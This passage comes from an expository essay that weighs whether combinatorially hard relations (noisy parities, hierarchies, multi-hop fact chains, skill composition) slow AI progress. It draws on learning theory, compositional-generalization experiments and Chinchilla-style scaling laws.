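Even a noisy parity is easy to learn for a learner that can run its own experiments. It can start from any example and change one input at a time. If the label changes, that input belongs to the secret group. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 1,001 tests. If a random 10 percent of results are wrong, the learner can repeat each test twenty-five times and take the majority result, and it will almost certainly find the whole group. A laboratory that can switch off one design choice at a time can use the same method, though each test may be an expensive training run. Parity is therefore hardest to learn from records that somebody else produced, such as text.

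### Relations that give partial clues

Some relations are much easier to learn than a parity of the same order, though people often assume they are equally hard. One example is the bad reaction, discussed earlier, that occurs only when a patient takes three particular medicines at once. If there are 1,000 medicines and each patient has a 1 percent chance of taking any one of them, about ten people in ten million patient records will have the reaction. All ten will be taking the same three medicines, and no other medicine is likely to appear more than two or three times among them. The three can therefore be found by counting how often each medicine appears, without checking all 166 million groups of three.

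The search gets harder if one patient in a thousand has the same symptoms for other reasons, because the ten cases are then hidden among ten thousand. But about 1,000 patients take both the first and the second medicine, and around eleven of them will have symptoms instead of the expected one. That excess stands out even among half a million pairs, so checking pairs can reveal the relation even though it has order three.

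Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which relations give such clues to a neural network. They code each input as +1 or −1, so that multiplying inputs gives their parity, and compare two targets:

- z₁z₂z₃
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The first is an ordinary parity of three inputs. In the second, z₁ has an effect by itself, since the target averages 1 when z₁ is +1 and −1 when z₁ is −1. Among the examples where z₁ is +1, the average is 2 if z₂ is +1 and 0 if it is −1, so the learner can identify z₂. It can then find z₃ in the same way, and never has to find more than one new input at a time. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn the second target, but not the first, from a number of examples proportional to n. A target can be learned from that few examples only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one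 new input. Apart from rare special cases, this condition is also sufficient.

Many relations have a few steps missing from the staircase. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap of a relation as the largest number of new inputs that a learner has to find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. They conjecture that training on n inputs takes about n^(leap−1) steps, with a minimum of about n, and have proved a version of this for some targets and two-layer networks. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target had four terms, containing one, five, nine and fourteen inputs, and each term included all the inputs of the term before. The network learned the terms one after another, with a long plateau before each. The last term added five new inputs, the most of any term, so the leap was five. There are about 75 million ways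 to choose five inputs from 100, compared with 4.4 × 10^16 ways to choose fourteen.

An extra term in the target can therefore make a relation much faster to learn. By the conjectured formula, learning a parity of six inputs takes about n⁵ steps, but only about n² if the target also contains a term for three of those six. With 1,000 inputs, this reduces the number of steps from 10¹⁵ to 10⁶, ignoring constant factors.

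### Hierarchies

Many complicated things consist of simpler parts, which have parts of their own. A face has eyes and a mouth, and an eye consists of edges and curves. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) created artificial data to measure how much this structure helps a learner. Their Random Hierarchy Model replaces a label with s high-level features, then each of those with s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The finished input therefore has d = s^L features. At every level, each feature can be written in m interchangeable ways, like synonyms. The learner sees only the label and the finished input.

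With c labels, there are c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible inputs. Two-layer networks had to be trained on a substantial fraction of them to learn the task. Networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels needed only about c·m^L examples. The table gives both numbers for ten labels, ten synonyms and features that split in two.

| Levels | Features in each input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
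|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 10^32 | 1 million |

Each extra level squares the number of possible inputs but only multiplies the number of examples the deep network needs by ten. The network keeps this increase small by finding synonyms, which are groups of low-level features that mean the same thing. Synonyms occur equally often with each label, so the network can treat them as one feature. This reduces eight features to four, and repeating it reduces four to two and then to one. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how many examples it takes to distinguish these frequencies from chance, and got the same formula, c·m^L.

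Their evidence for the formula was experimental, supported by an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that about m^L examples are enough for a deep network that learns one layer at a time. Their network is given the number of features that belong together, which makes its task easier than a language model's. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples. Deep networks may not need labels to learn the hierarchy. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that they can infer it from correlations among the tokens.

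Cagnetta and colleagues roughly checked the formula against CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If the photographs had three levels and between five and fifteen synonyms, the formula would give about 1,000 to 30,000 photographs, which is similar to the number modern networks need. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, so this is weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

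A hierarchy alone doesn't make a task easy to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues also changed the rules so that every low-level feature occurred equally often with every label. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs. The original task had been easy because its low-level features were correlated with the label. Parity is a special case of the altered model.

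### Intermediate steps

When the data contain no partial clues, a teacher can add them. The parity of six inputs can be computed in five steps by combining two inputs, then combining the result with a third, and so on. If the training data include the correct result of every step, the learner can search for each step's pair separately. There are 499,500 pairs to consider at the first step and slightly more at each later one, because the earlier results become available as inputs. That makes 2,507,510 candidates in all, instead of 1.4 × 10^15.

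*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved a result of this kind for an older type of network that reads its input in sequence. The number of training updates needed to learn a parity over half the inputs grew polynomially with the number of inputs if the data included the intermediate results, and exponentially if it didn't. Kim and Suzuki extended this to a simple transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They arranged the secret inputs in a tree of pairs and let the network write out the result of each pair, a simple form of chain of thought. Given the correct intermediate results and slightly more than n² examples, the network learns the parity in a single update. Part of the network is designed to compute the parity of two inputs, so training only has to teach it which inputs to combine.

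Kim and Suzuki also trained such networks on 64 inputs, 32 of them secret, using 100,000 examples. A network trained on the final answer alone never did better than guessing. Another could compare its work with the intermediate results but had to build each step on its own earlier output, and its mistakes accumulated until the final answer was no better than chance. Two methods succeeded: giving the network the correct earlier results at each step during training, and blanking out later steps until the earlier ones contained useful information.

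Wen and colleagues measured how many examples standard transformers need to learn parities. Without written steps, ten million examples were not enough to learn a parity of four inputs out of 100. With written steps, the network learned parities of 20 to 100 inputs, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs in the parity. Repeating examples also helped. Most of their networks learned a parity of six inputs out of twenty without written steps after up to 1,000 passes through the same 10,000 examples. With written steps, five passes were enough. One network succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million, so more data is not always better for this kind of problem.

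Worked solutions to real problems may be useful for the same reason. In a written parity solution, each step depends on only one or two earlier items. Wen and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2-7B concentrated its attention on fewer earlier words when school mathematics problems came with worked solutions. This is indirect evidence that each step in those solutions also depends on only a few earlier items.

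In all of the successful chain-of-thought experiments with parity, the training data contained the correct intermediate results, so these experiments don't prove that a model can avoid the combinatorial difficulty by thinking for longer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that room for intermediate work does not help a transformer if nothing guides what it writes there. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for parity with written steps than without. It also describes as a conjecture the related general claim that transformers need a chain of thought to learn efficiently when no small group of inputs helps predict the answer.

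Two papers from 2025 study weaker forms of help. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, the learner sees part of a solution and has to find the rest. Revealing one input of a three-input parity leaves a two-input parity, which needs on the order of n examples instead of n². In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, only some of the training examples contain the steps, and the rest give only the answer. The model is then trained further with rewards, which in one version it gets only when everything it wrote is correct. The paper also cites a much more general result: a network can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as the training data include the steps of the calculation.

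The cost of finding six related concepts among 1,000 therefore depends on what the learner has to go on:

| Available information | Candidates to consider | If the number of concepts doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final result | 1.4 × 10^15 | 64 times as many |
| A signal from three of the six, then from all six | 331 million | 8 times as many |
| The correct result of each pairwise step | 2.5 million | 4 times as many |
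| A new signal each time the learner adds a correct concept | 5,985 | Twice as many |

The relation has order six in every row, but the growth rate depends on how many concepts the learner has to find at once. The third premise is therefore too general. A sceptic would have to show that the relations that matter for AI research require finding many concepts at once.

### A test for any body of knowledge

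Two questions help to tell whether the difficulty of learning a field's relations grows combinatorially. Do partial combinations carry a signal, and can anyone check the intermediate results? The answer to the first depends on the amount of data as well as on the relation, because a learner can't use a signal too faint to detect in the available data. Detecting that a concept changes the frequency of an outcome by one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 examples, and more if there are many concepts to compare. Detecting a change a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many.

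Ren and colleagues add two conditions under which a signal from the parts is enough to learn one layer at a time. The learner must be able to fit the parts without picking up errors from the levels above, and it must be able to reuse what it learns about them at the next level. Ren and colleagues don't claim that learning is impossible without these conditions.

The second question is easy to answer too optimistically, because a check has to show that a step is useful as well as correct. Anyone can verify the parity of two inputs, but that doesn't reveal whether the two belong to the secret group. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true without showing that it helps prove the theorem. The intermediate results in the parity experiments were both correct and useful because whoever prepared the data already knew which inputs were in the secret group.

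In ordinary programming, a partly working program often passes some of its tests, and a programmer can check each function against what the finished program needs. Encryption is designed to prevent both kinds of feedback, so a key with most of its digits right should reveal nothing. In AI research, switching off one design choice often changes the result, and small training runs give an early indication of what a large one will do. The sceptic's best candidates for relations that are combinatorially hard to learn are combinations of design choices that affect the result only when used together at full scale.

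## Testing whether language models combine what they know

Theory can identify relations that would be hard to learn, but it takes experiments to find out how many examples a language model needs. To test for a combinatorial bottleneck, experimenters first teach a model the parts separately, such as single facts or operations. They then train it on some combinations of those parts and test it on the rest. The most important step is to repeat this with more parts and measure how the required number of training combinations grows.

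Suppose a model has to combine twenty operations, and a combination is any two in a row, including the same one twice. That makes 400 combinations, and the model passes the exam after training on 200 of them. With forty operations, there are 1,600 combinations. If the model now needs to train on 800, the requirement has quadrupled along with the number of combinations, as the sceptic's third premise predicts. If it needs 400, the requirement has only doubled, along with the number of operations. Testing only one size is a common mistake, because a failure with twenty operations shows that combining them is hard, but not how much harder it would be with forty.

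Two other faults can make a model look better than it is. One is that the combination was already in the training data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) therefore counts a combination as new only if it is missing from every stage of training after the first. The other is that the model can use a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer correctly without knowing her birth year. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped every question whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, when the best models knew the separate facts, they combined them about 80 percent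 of the time if the missing link was a country, but only about 5 percent of the time if it was a year.

Companies keep most of the training data for their frontier models secret, so outside researchers can't ensure that a particular fact was left out. The most careful experiments therefore use small models, invented facts or both.

### Facts that work in one direction

The simplest test trains a model on a fact in one direction and withholds the reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have seen the pairs before. They fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then prompted them with only the description.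 The models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

This failure was striking, but by the sceptic's standards it would take little extra data to fix. A model that has to be trained on every fact in both directions needs at most twice as many sentences, however many concepts there are. The failure also depends on how the model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that on one reversal task, GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80 percent, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, scored zero. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

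In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks. The researchers argue that training on more text, even the whole internet, won't solve the problem by itself because most facts are rare.

### Chains of facts answered in one pass

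The best evidence for a combinatorial cost comes from Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They invented people linked by relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They then trained small networks on every individual fact and on some questions that chain facts together, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer. A question that chains k facts has k hops. The networks had to answer in one pass, without first writing down who Jennifer's instructor was.

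The larger version had 500 people and 20 relations. Questions started from 100 of the people, so there were 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplied that number by 20. The smaller version had half as many people and relations. Yao and colleagues counted a task as learned when a network answered more than 80 percent of the withheld questions correctly.

| People and relations | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
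|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 10 | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 250 and 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 500 and 20 | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 500 and 20 | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The requirements are approximate, because Yao and colleagues tried only a few sizes of training set. The network for the larger version got 6.3 percent of answers right when trained on one million four-hop questions, and 100 percent when trained on two million.

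For three-hop questions, doubling the number of people and the number of relations multiplied the training data required by ten and the number of possible questions by sixteen. For four-hop questions, the increases were twenty-five and thirty-two times. The data requirement therefore grew a little more slowly than the number of combinations, but much faster than the number of people or relations. This is close to what the sceptic's third premise predicts. To check that the number of combinations was responsible, rather than the length of the chain, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, which cut the possible sequences of relations from 160,000 to 400. A training set of 20,000 questions was then enough, although every question still chained four facts.

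However, the networks needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, or 0.6 percent of those possible, when they learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones. Mixing in the same easier questions without putting them first helped much less. Even with the better order, the networks needed more questions as hops were added, from 40,000 for three hops to 100,000 for four. The problem also persisted in networks of up to 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

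Larger models also have trouble combining facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. They combined the invented facts with high accuracy when allowed to write out the steps.

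More recent results suggest that ordinary training teaches little of this skill, even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, matches three more people to them by birth year, and ends with a question that requires combining two of these facts. Guessing gets a third of the answers right, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text. All of these were base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into assistants, so finished products may do much better. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training instead of saving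 them for the end.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a reason for such failures that has little to do with the number of combinations. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions that combined only some of them. The model learned to answer new questions in which one of the other facts came first, but stayed near chance when one came second.

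In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate item and the upper layers have to look up the second fact about it. But when a fact appears only by itself in training, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers learn only to output the result. The fact is then unavailable in the upper layers, where the second hop needs it. Zhang and colleagues then made the upper and lower halves of the network share parameters and passed the information through twice. This version could answer all the kinds of question on which the original had failed, without training on any of the missing combinations.

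Yao and colleagues also found that networks look up each hop in later layers than the previous hop, so a network should run out of layers if the chain is long enough. They proved a minimum number of layers for a chain of a given length, but the theorem is very weak. For a network with 768 hidden units, twelve attention heads and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops.

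### Rare concepts and rare pairs

The sceptic's case also draws on research into models trained on captioned pictures. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often concepts appear in a model's training data with how well the model handles them. The recognition models were each trained on between about 3 million and 400 million pictures, and the tests included seventeen sets of images, covering subjects such as birds, flowers and aircraft. Each time the number of examples of a concept grew by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount. If ten times as many pictures of a bird add five percentage points to accuracy, a further ten points would take another hundredfold increase.

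The number of pictures needed grows exponentially with the accuracy wanted for each concept, but not with the number of concepts. If every concept needs 10,000 pictures to reach a given accuracy, twice as many concepts need at most twice as many pictures. The growth would be combinatorial only if a model also had to see each pair of concepts together. Suppose two concepts each appear in one picture out of a thousand, independently of each other. A collection of 400 million pictures then has 400,000 pictures of each and about 400 of both. Three such concepts would probably never appear together.

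Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether vision models need to see every combination of concepts, such as shapes and colours. They varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations in the training set. More data did not help by itself, but a wider variety of combinations did. Given enough variety, the models came to represent a picture as a sum of separate contributions, one from each concept. A hundred shapes and a hundred colours then require 200 contributions instead of 10,000 combinations. Uselis and colleagues proved that a model with this structure can handle every combination after seeing only a few. Two widely used vision models, CLIP and DINO, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they have this structure only in part.

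### Combinations that nobody taught

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of why language models should be able to combine skills they have never seen together. In their account, understanding a piece of text takes several skills at once, and there are far more combinations of skills than texts. A model that gets better at predicting all kinds of new text therefore can't be improving by learning each combination separately. The theory assumes that prediction improves, so it doesn't explain how much compute the improvement requires.

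Arora and Goyal then helped design a test, which Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) describe in *Skill-Mix*. The evaluator picks k skills at random from a list and asks a model for a short text that uses them all. A list of 1,000 skills has about 8 trillion possible groups of five. A training set of 17 trillion tokens has only about two tokens for each group, and even a short paragraph takes dozens, so the training data can't include an example of most groups. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it was combining them in new ways.

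This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to train on each combination of skills. But the skills in a short text can be used independently, with a metaphor in one clause and a logical inference in the next. In a chain of facts, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and Skill-Mix hardly tests that kind of dependence.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, measured how the amount of training has to grow. They made artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a table of numbers. For each task, they added a few of these tables together in varying proportions to make a small network that turned inputs into outputs. They then trained a second network to predict the outputs from the input and a description of the task. With sixteen modules and at most three per task, the second network accounted for 95 to 100 percent of the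 variation in the outputs of tasks withheld from training, whichever of six kinds of description it received.

As Redhardt and colleagues added modules, the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also proved that a network can handle every task with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of possible groups of three modules from 560 to 4,960, but that number of neurons only has to double. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a network, though it often did in these experiments.

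Success depended on which combinations were in the training set. Every module had to appear, and the modules could not be split into groups that never appeared together. If modules A to H never appeared in the same task as modules I to P, for example, the network could not learn how the two groups fit together. The network also failed when some modules appeared too rarely.

Making a network bigger does not make up for a lack of this variety, at least among small networks. *COGITAO* (2025) found that increasing network size from one million to 25 million parameters brought no noticeable improvement on new combinations in a set of visual puzzles. Redhardt and colleagues' tasks are also easier to learn because the modules' contributions are added together. A parity task, in which no part gives a clue to the answer on its own, would be a much harder test.

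### Practising combinations for a reward

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a language model to combine operations by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the operations were 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated letters, and another puts brackets around each letter. Applying these two in turn to "aab" gives "ab" and then "«a»«b»". The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess from the names what they did, and it learned each one separately before the main experiment.

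Yuan and colleagues then divided the functions into two sets. They trained the model to combine functions from one set and tested it on combinations from the other. After training on single functions only, it got about 90 percent of single functions right, less than 25 percent of pairs and almost none of the longer combinations. After training on pairs, it improved from 5 percent to about 30 percent on combinations of three, and from 1 percent to 15 percent on combinations of four.

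The reward mattered as well as the data. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, it scored 15 percent on new pairs and at most 2.6 percent on combinations of three.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 percent of problems with three numbers. If it had also practised combining string functions, it solved 35 percent, although it had never practised Countdown with rewards. A model that had practised on strings but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. A learner that can reuse a general skill of combining things has to learn fewer combinations from scratch than the sceptic's count of relations assumes.

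Accuracy still fell quickly with length, from 64 percent on pairs of functions to about 30 percent on combinations of three and 15 percent on combinations of four. Each extra function roughly halved it, and at that rate the model would solve about one in 400 combinations of ten. But most of the remaining mistakes on combinations of three were errors in applying a single function, and a model can become more reliable at single functions without seeing more combinations. If it applied each function correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve about 90 percent of combinations of ten.

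Other experiments also suggest that models need some practice at combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill alone, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks also improves the skills they draw on.

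*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on problems that join two questions, where the second needs the answer to the first. On problems that join three questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent after this training, compared with 40 percent after similar training on single questions. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent, compared with 58 percent.

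Researchers disagree about whether rewards alone can teach a model to combine what it knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already studied worked examples with two parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely explanation is that a model can learn only from rewards it sometimes earns. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-part problems when reinforcement learning began, whereas a model that starts with longer problems may almost never succeed.

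The results of *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On chains of four string functions, a model trained by reinforcement learning from a cold start stayed below 3 percent accuracy. A warm-up with worked combinations brought the model to about 40 percent on one set of problems and 48 percent on another. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 50 and 61 percent with half as much training.

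### Why both groups of results can be right

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model writes down its intermediate results. Yao and colleagues' larger version has 16 million possible four-hop questions, but only 8,000 facts. Once a model has learned the facts and the procedure, it can answer any of these questions with four lookups if it writes down each person before looking for the next. If it answers in one pass, it has to do all four lookups inside the network, and Yao and colleagues' networks needed two million examples to learn how. Yuan and colleagues' model could write out the result of each function, so it could solve combinations of functions it had never practised together.

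A model that writes out its steps needs computation that grows with the number of steps each time it is used, instead of training that grows with the number of combinations. The sceptic's third premise is therefore much more plausible for tasks that a model has to do in one pass than for research, where it can take notes. The premise would still apply to problems with no useful intermediate results to write down.

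The variety of the training combinations also matters. Zhang and colleagues' original model failed when a fact had never appeared as the second hop in training, and Redhardt and colleagues' networks failed when some modules were never combined with the rest. In both cases, each part had to be trained in combination with some others, but not with all of them. Suppose each of 100 operations has to follow twenty others in training before a model can use it anywhere. That takes 2,000 of the 9,900 possible pairs. With 200 operations, it takes 4,000 of 39,800. Doubling the number of operations therefore doubles the number of training pairs needed but roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, as long as twenty partners are still enough.

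Models trained with reinforcement learning can also handle larger combinations than the ones they practised. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers, using arrangements of operations that were not in their training. They remained weak at expressions whose nested part comes on the right, such as 3 × (8 − (2 + 1)), so knowing the operations doesn't make every arrangement of them equally easy.

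A model that combines known parts well may still be unable to invent a new one. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they fully solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined familiar elements in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, but still almost none that involved a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as a perfectly periodic path. AI research may sometimes need this kind of invention, but that would be a different bottleneck from the number of relations among known concepts.

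## Whether scaling laws bear the marks of relation learning

Experiments with invented facts show what small models need to combine the facts they have learned. For large models, scaling laws are the best record of how extra resources improve performance. If the difficulty of learning relations is what slows progress, the shape of the scaling curve might show it.

The usual formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

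L is the loss, a model's average penalty per token on text it has not seen. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one in ten. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. The sum of those two terms is the reducible loss.

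Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Their fits left out E, the floor on loss, and this omission makes progress look much slower than it is. They put the exponent for parameters at 0.076, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. With the floor included and an exponent of 0.34, halving the part of the loss that depends on parameters takes about eight times as many.

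The version with a floor comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. People often call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after this model. Its rounded exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

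Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The fitting program in the original paper had stopped too early, as one of that paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original exponents implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

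### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute allows N × D to grow tenfold. With the original exponents, the loss is lowest if the model has 2.8 times as many parameters and is trained on 3.5 times as many tokens. The parameter term is then multiplied by 2.8^−0.34 and the data term by 3.5^−0.28. Both factors are about 0.70, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

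The reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154 here, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute. The refit makes a modest correction to one exponent, which changes the power to −0.178. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

These percentages apply only to the reducible part of the loss. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.92, a drop of less than 3 percent. The original fit has a lower floor and a reducible part of 0.23, so the two fits also differ in how much further the loss could fall.

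The formula is more reliable for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data than for predicting loss far outside the range it was fitted to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to scale parameters and data together holds under various changes to the analysis. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula does poorly at predicting the loss of large runs from small ones, and gets worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) found that the formula's errors far outside the fitted range were three to seven times as large as those inside it.

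Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, add that the exponents are not really constant. When they fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, the data exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The measurements are therefore too imprecise to show that an explanation matches an exponent to two decimal places.

### The curve that a combinatorial cost would produce

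The scaling law clearly supports the sceptic's fourth premise as far as loss is concerned, since each further halving takes 49 to 90 times as much compute. It is harder to tell whether relations are responsible, because a compute requirement that grows combinatorially can also produce a power law. Suppose a learner has to spend compute on every possible group of k concepts. The compute needed to handle n concepts grows as n^k, so ten times the compute lets it handle 10^(1/k) times as many. That is 3.2 times as many for pairs and 1.5 times as many for groups of six.

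The exponent alone can't reveal how many concepts each relation involves, because nobody knows how loss depends on the number of concepts, n. If the reducible loss were inversely proportional to n, an exponent of 0.154 would imply groups of six or seven. But if the loss fell as n^−0.3, a learner that only had to learn pairs would produce almost the same curve. So would a learner that didn't have to learn combinations at all, if the loss fell as n^−0.15.

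If the compute needed grew exponentially with the number of concepts, as it would if every group of any size had to be learned separately, the number of concepts learned would grow only with the logarithm of compute. If reducible loss were inversely proportional to that number, going from 10^20 to 10^24 operations would cut it by 17 percent, whereas the original Chinchilla exponents give 76 percent. Halving the reducible loss from its level at 10^24 operations would take 10^48 operations. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from a power law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, which would be hard to explain if the true curve were this flat.

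### Rare skills come later

One explanation of the power law relies on differences in how often concepts come up, not on relations between them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model learns pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which they are needed to predict text follow a power law.

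To see how this produces a scaling law, suppose that predicting text requires the nth most common skill with a frequency proportional to n^−1.34. The frequencies of all the skills after the nth then add up to a total proportional to n^−0.34, which is the loss that remains once a model has learned the first n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, so the loss falls as N^−0.34.

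The number of skills a model learns grows more slowly with data than with parameters. If a model has to see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it, doubling the text lets it learn only 1.68 times as many skills, because the later ones are rarer. The data exponent should then be 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. That is fairly close to the 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit but well below the 0.37 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which has a standard error of only 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quanta model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

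Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity problems of the kind described earlier, each with its own three secret inputs out of 100. Some problems came up much more often than others. The network learned each problem suddenly, roughly from most common to least common, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as a power law.

This experiment is useful for judging the sceptic's argument because every skill in it is combinatorially hard. A hundred inputs form 161,700 groups of three, and 200 inputs form about eight times as many. Yet the slope of the average curve came from the frequencies of the problems. Since all the problems have the same order, using 200 inputs should increase the training each one needs by about the same factor, which moves the curve to the right without changing its slope. Skills can therefore be combinatorially hard to learn without this affecting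 the scaling law's exponent. The slope would change if the rarer skills also had higher orders, because each new skill would then need more training as well as being less useful.

The evidence that language models learn quanta is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that called for similar adjustments to the model's parameters. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2. The prediction also came from a fit without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including a floor nearly doubles the exponent, which would bring the predicted slope closer to the measured one.

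Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that predictions of most tokens improve gradually, as if each depended on many skills, and that there may be no indivisible units at all. Their basic model also treats skills as independent, which leaves out relations between them, though they suggest that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others might be more realistic.

### Crowded concepts interfere

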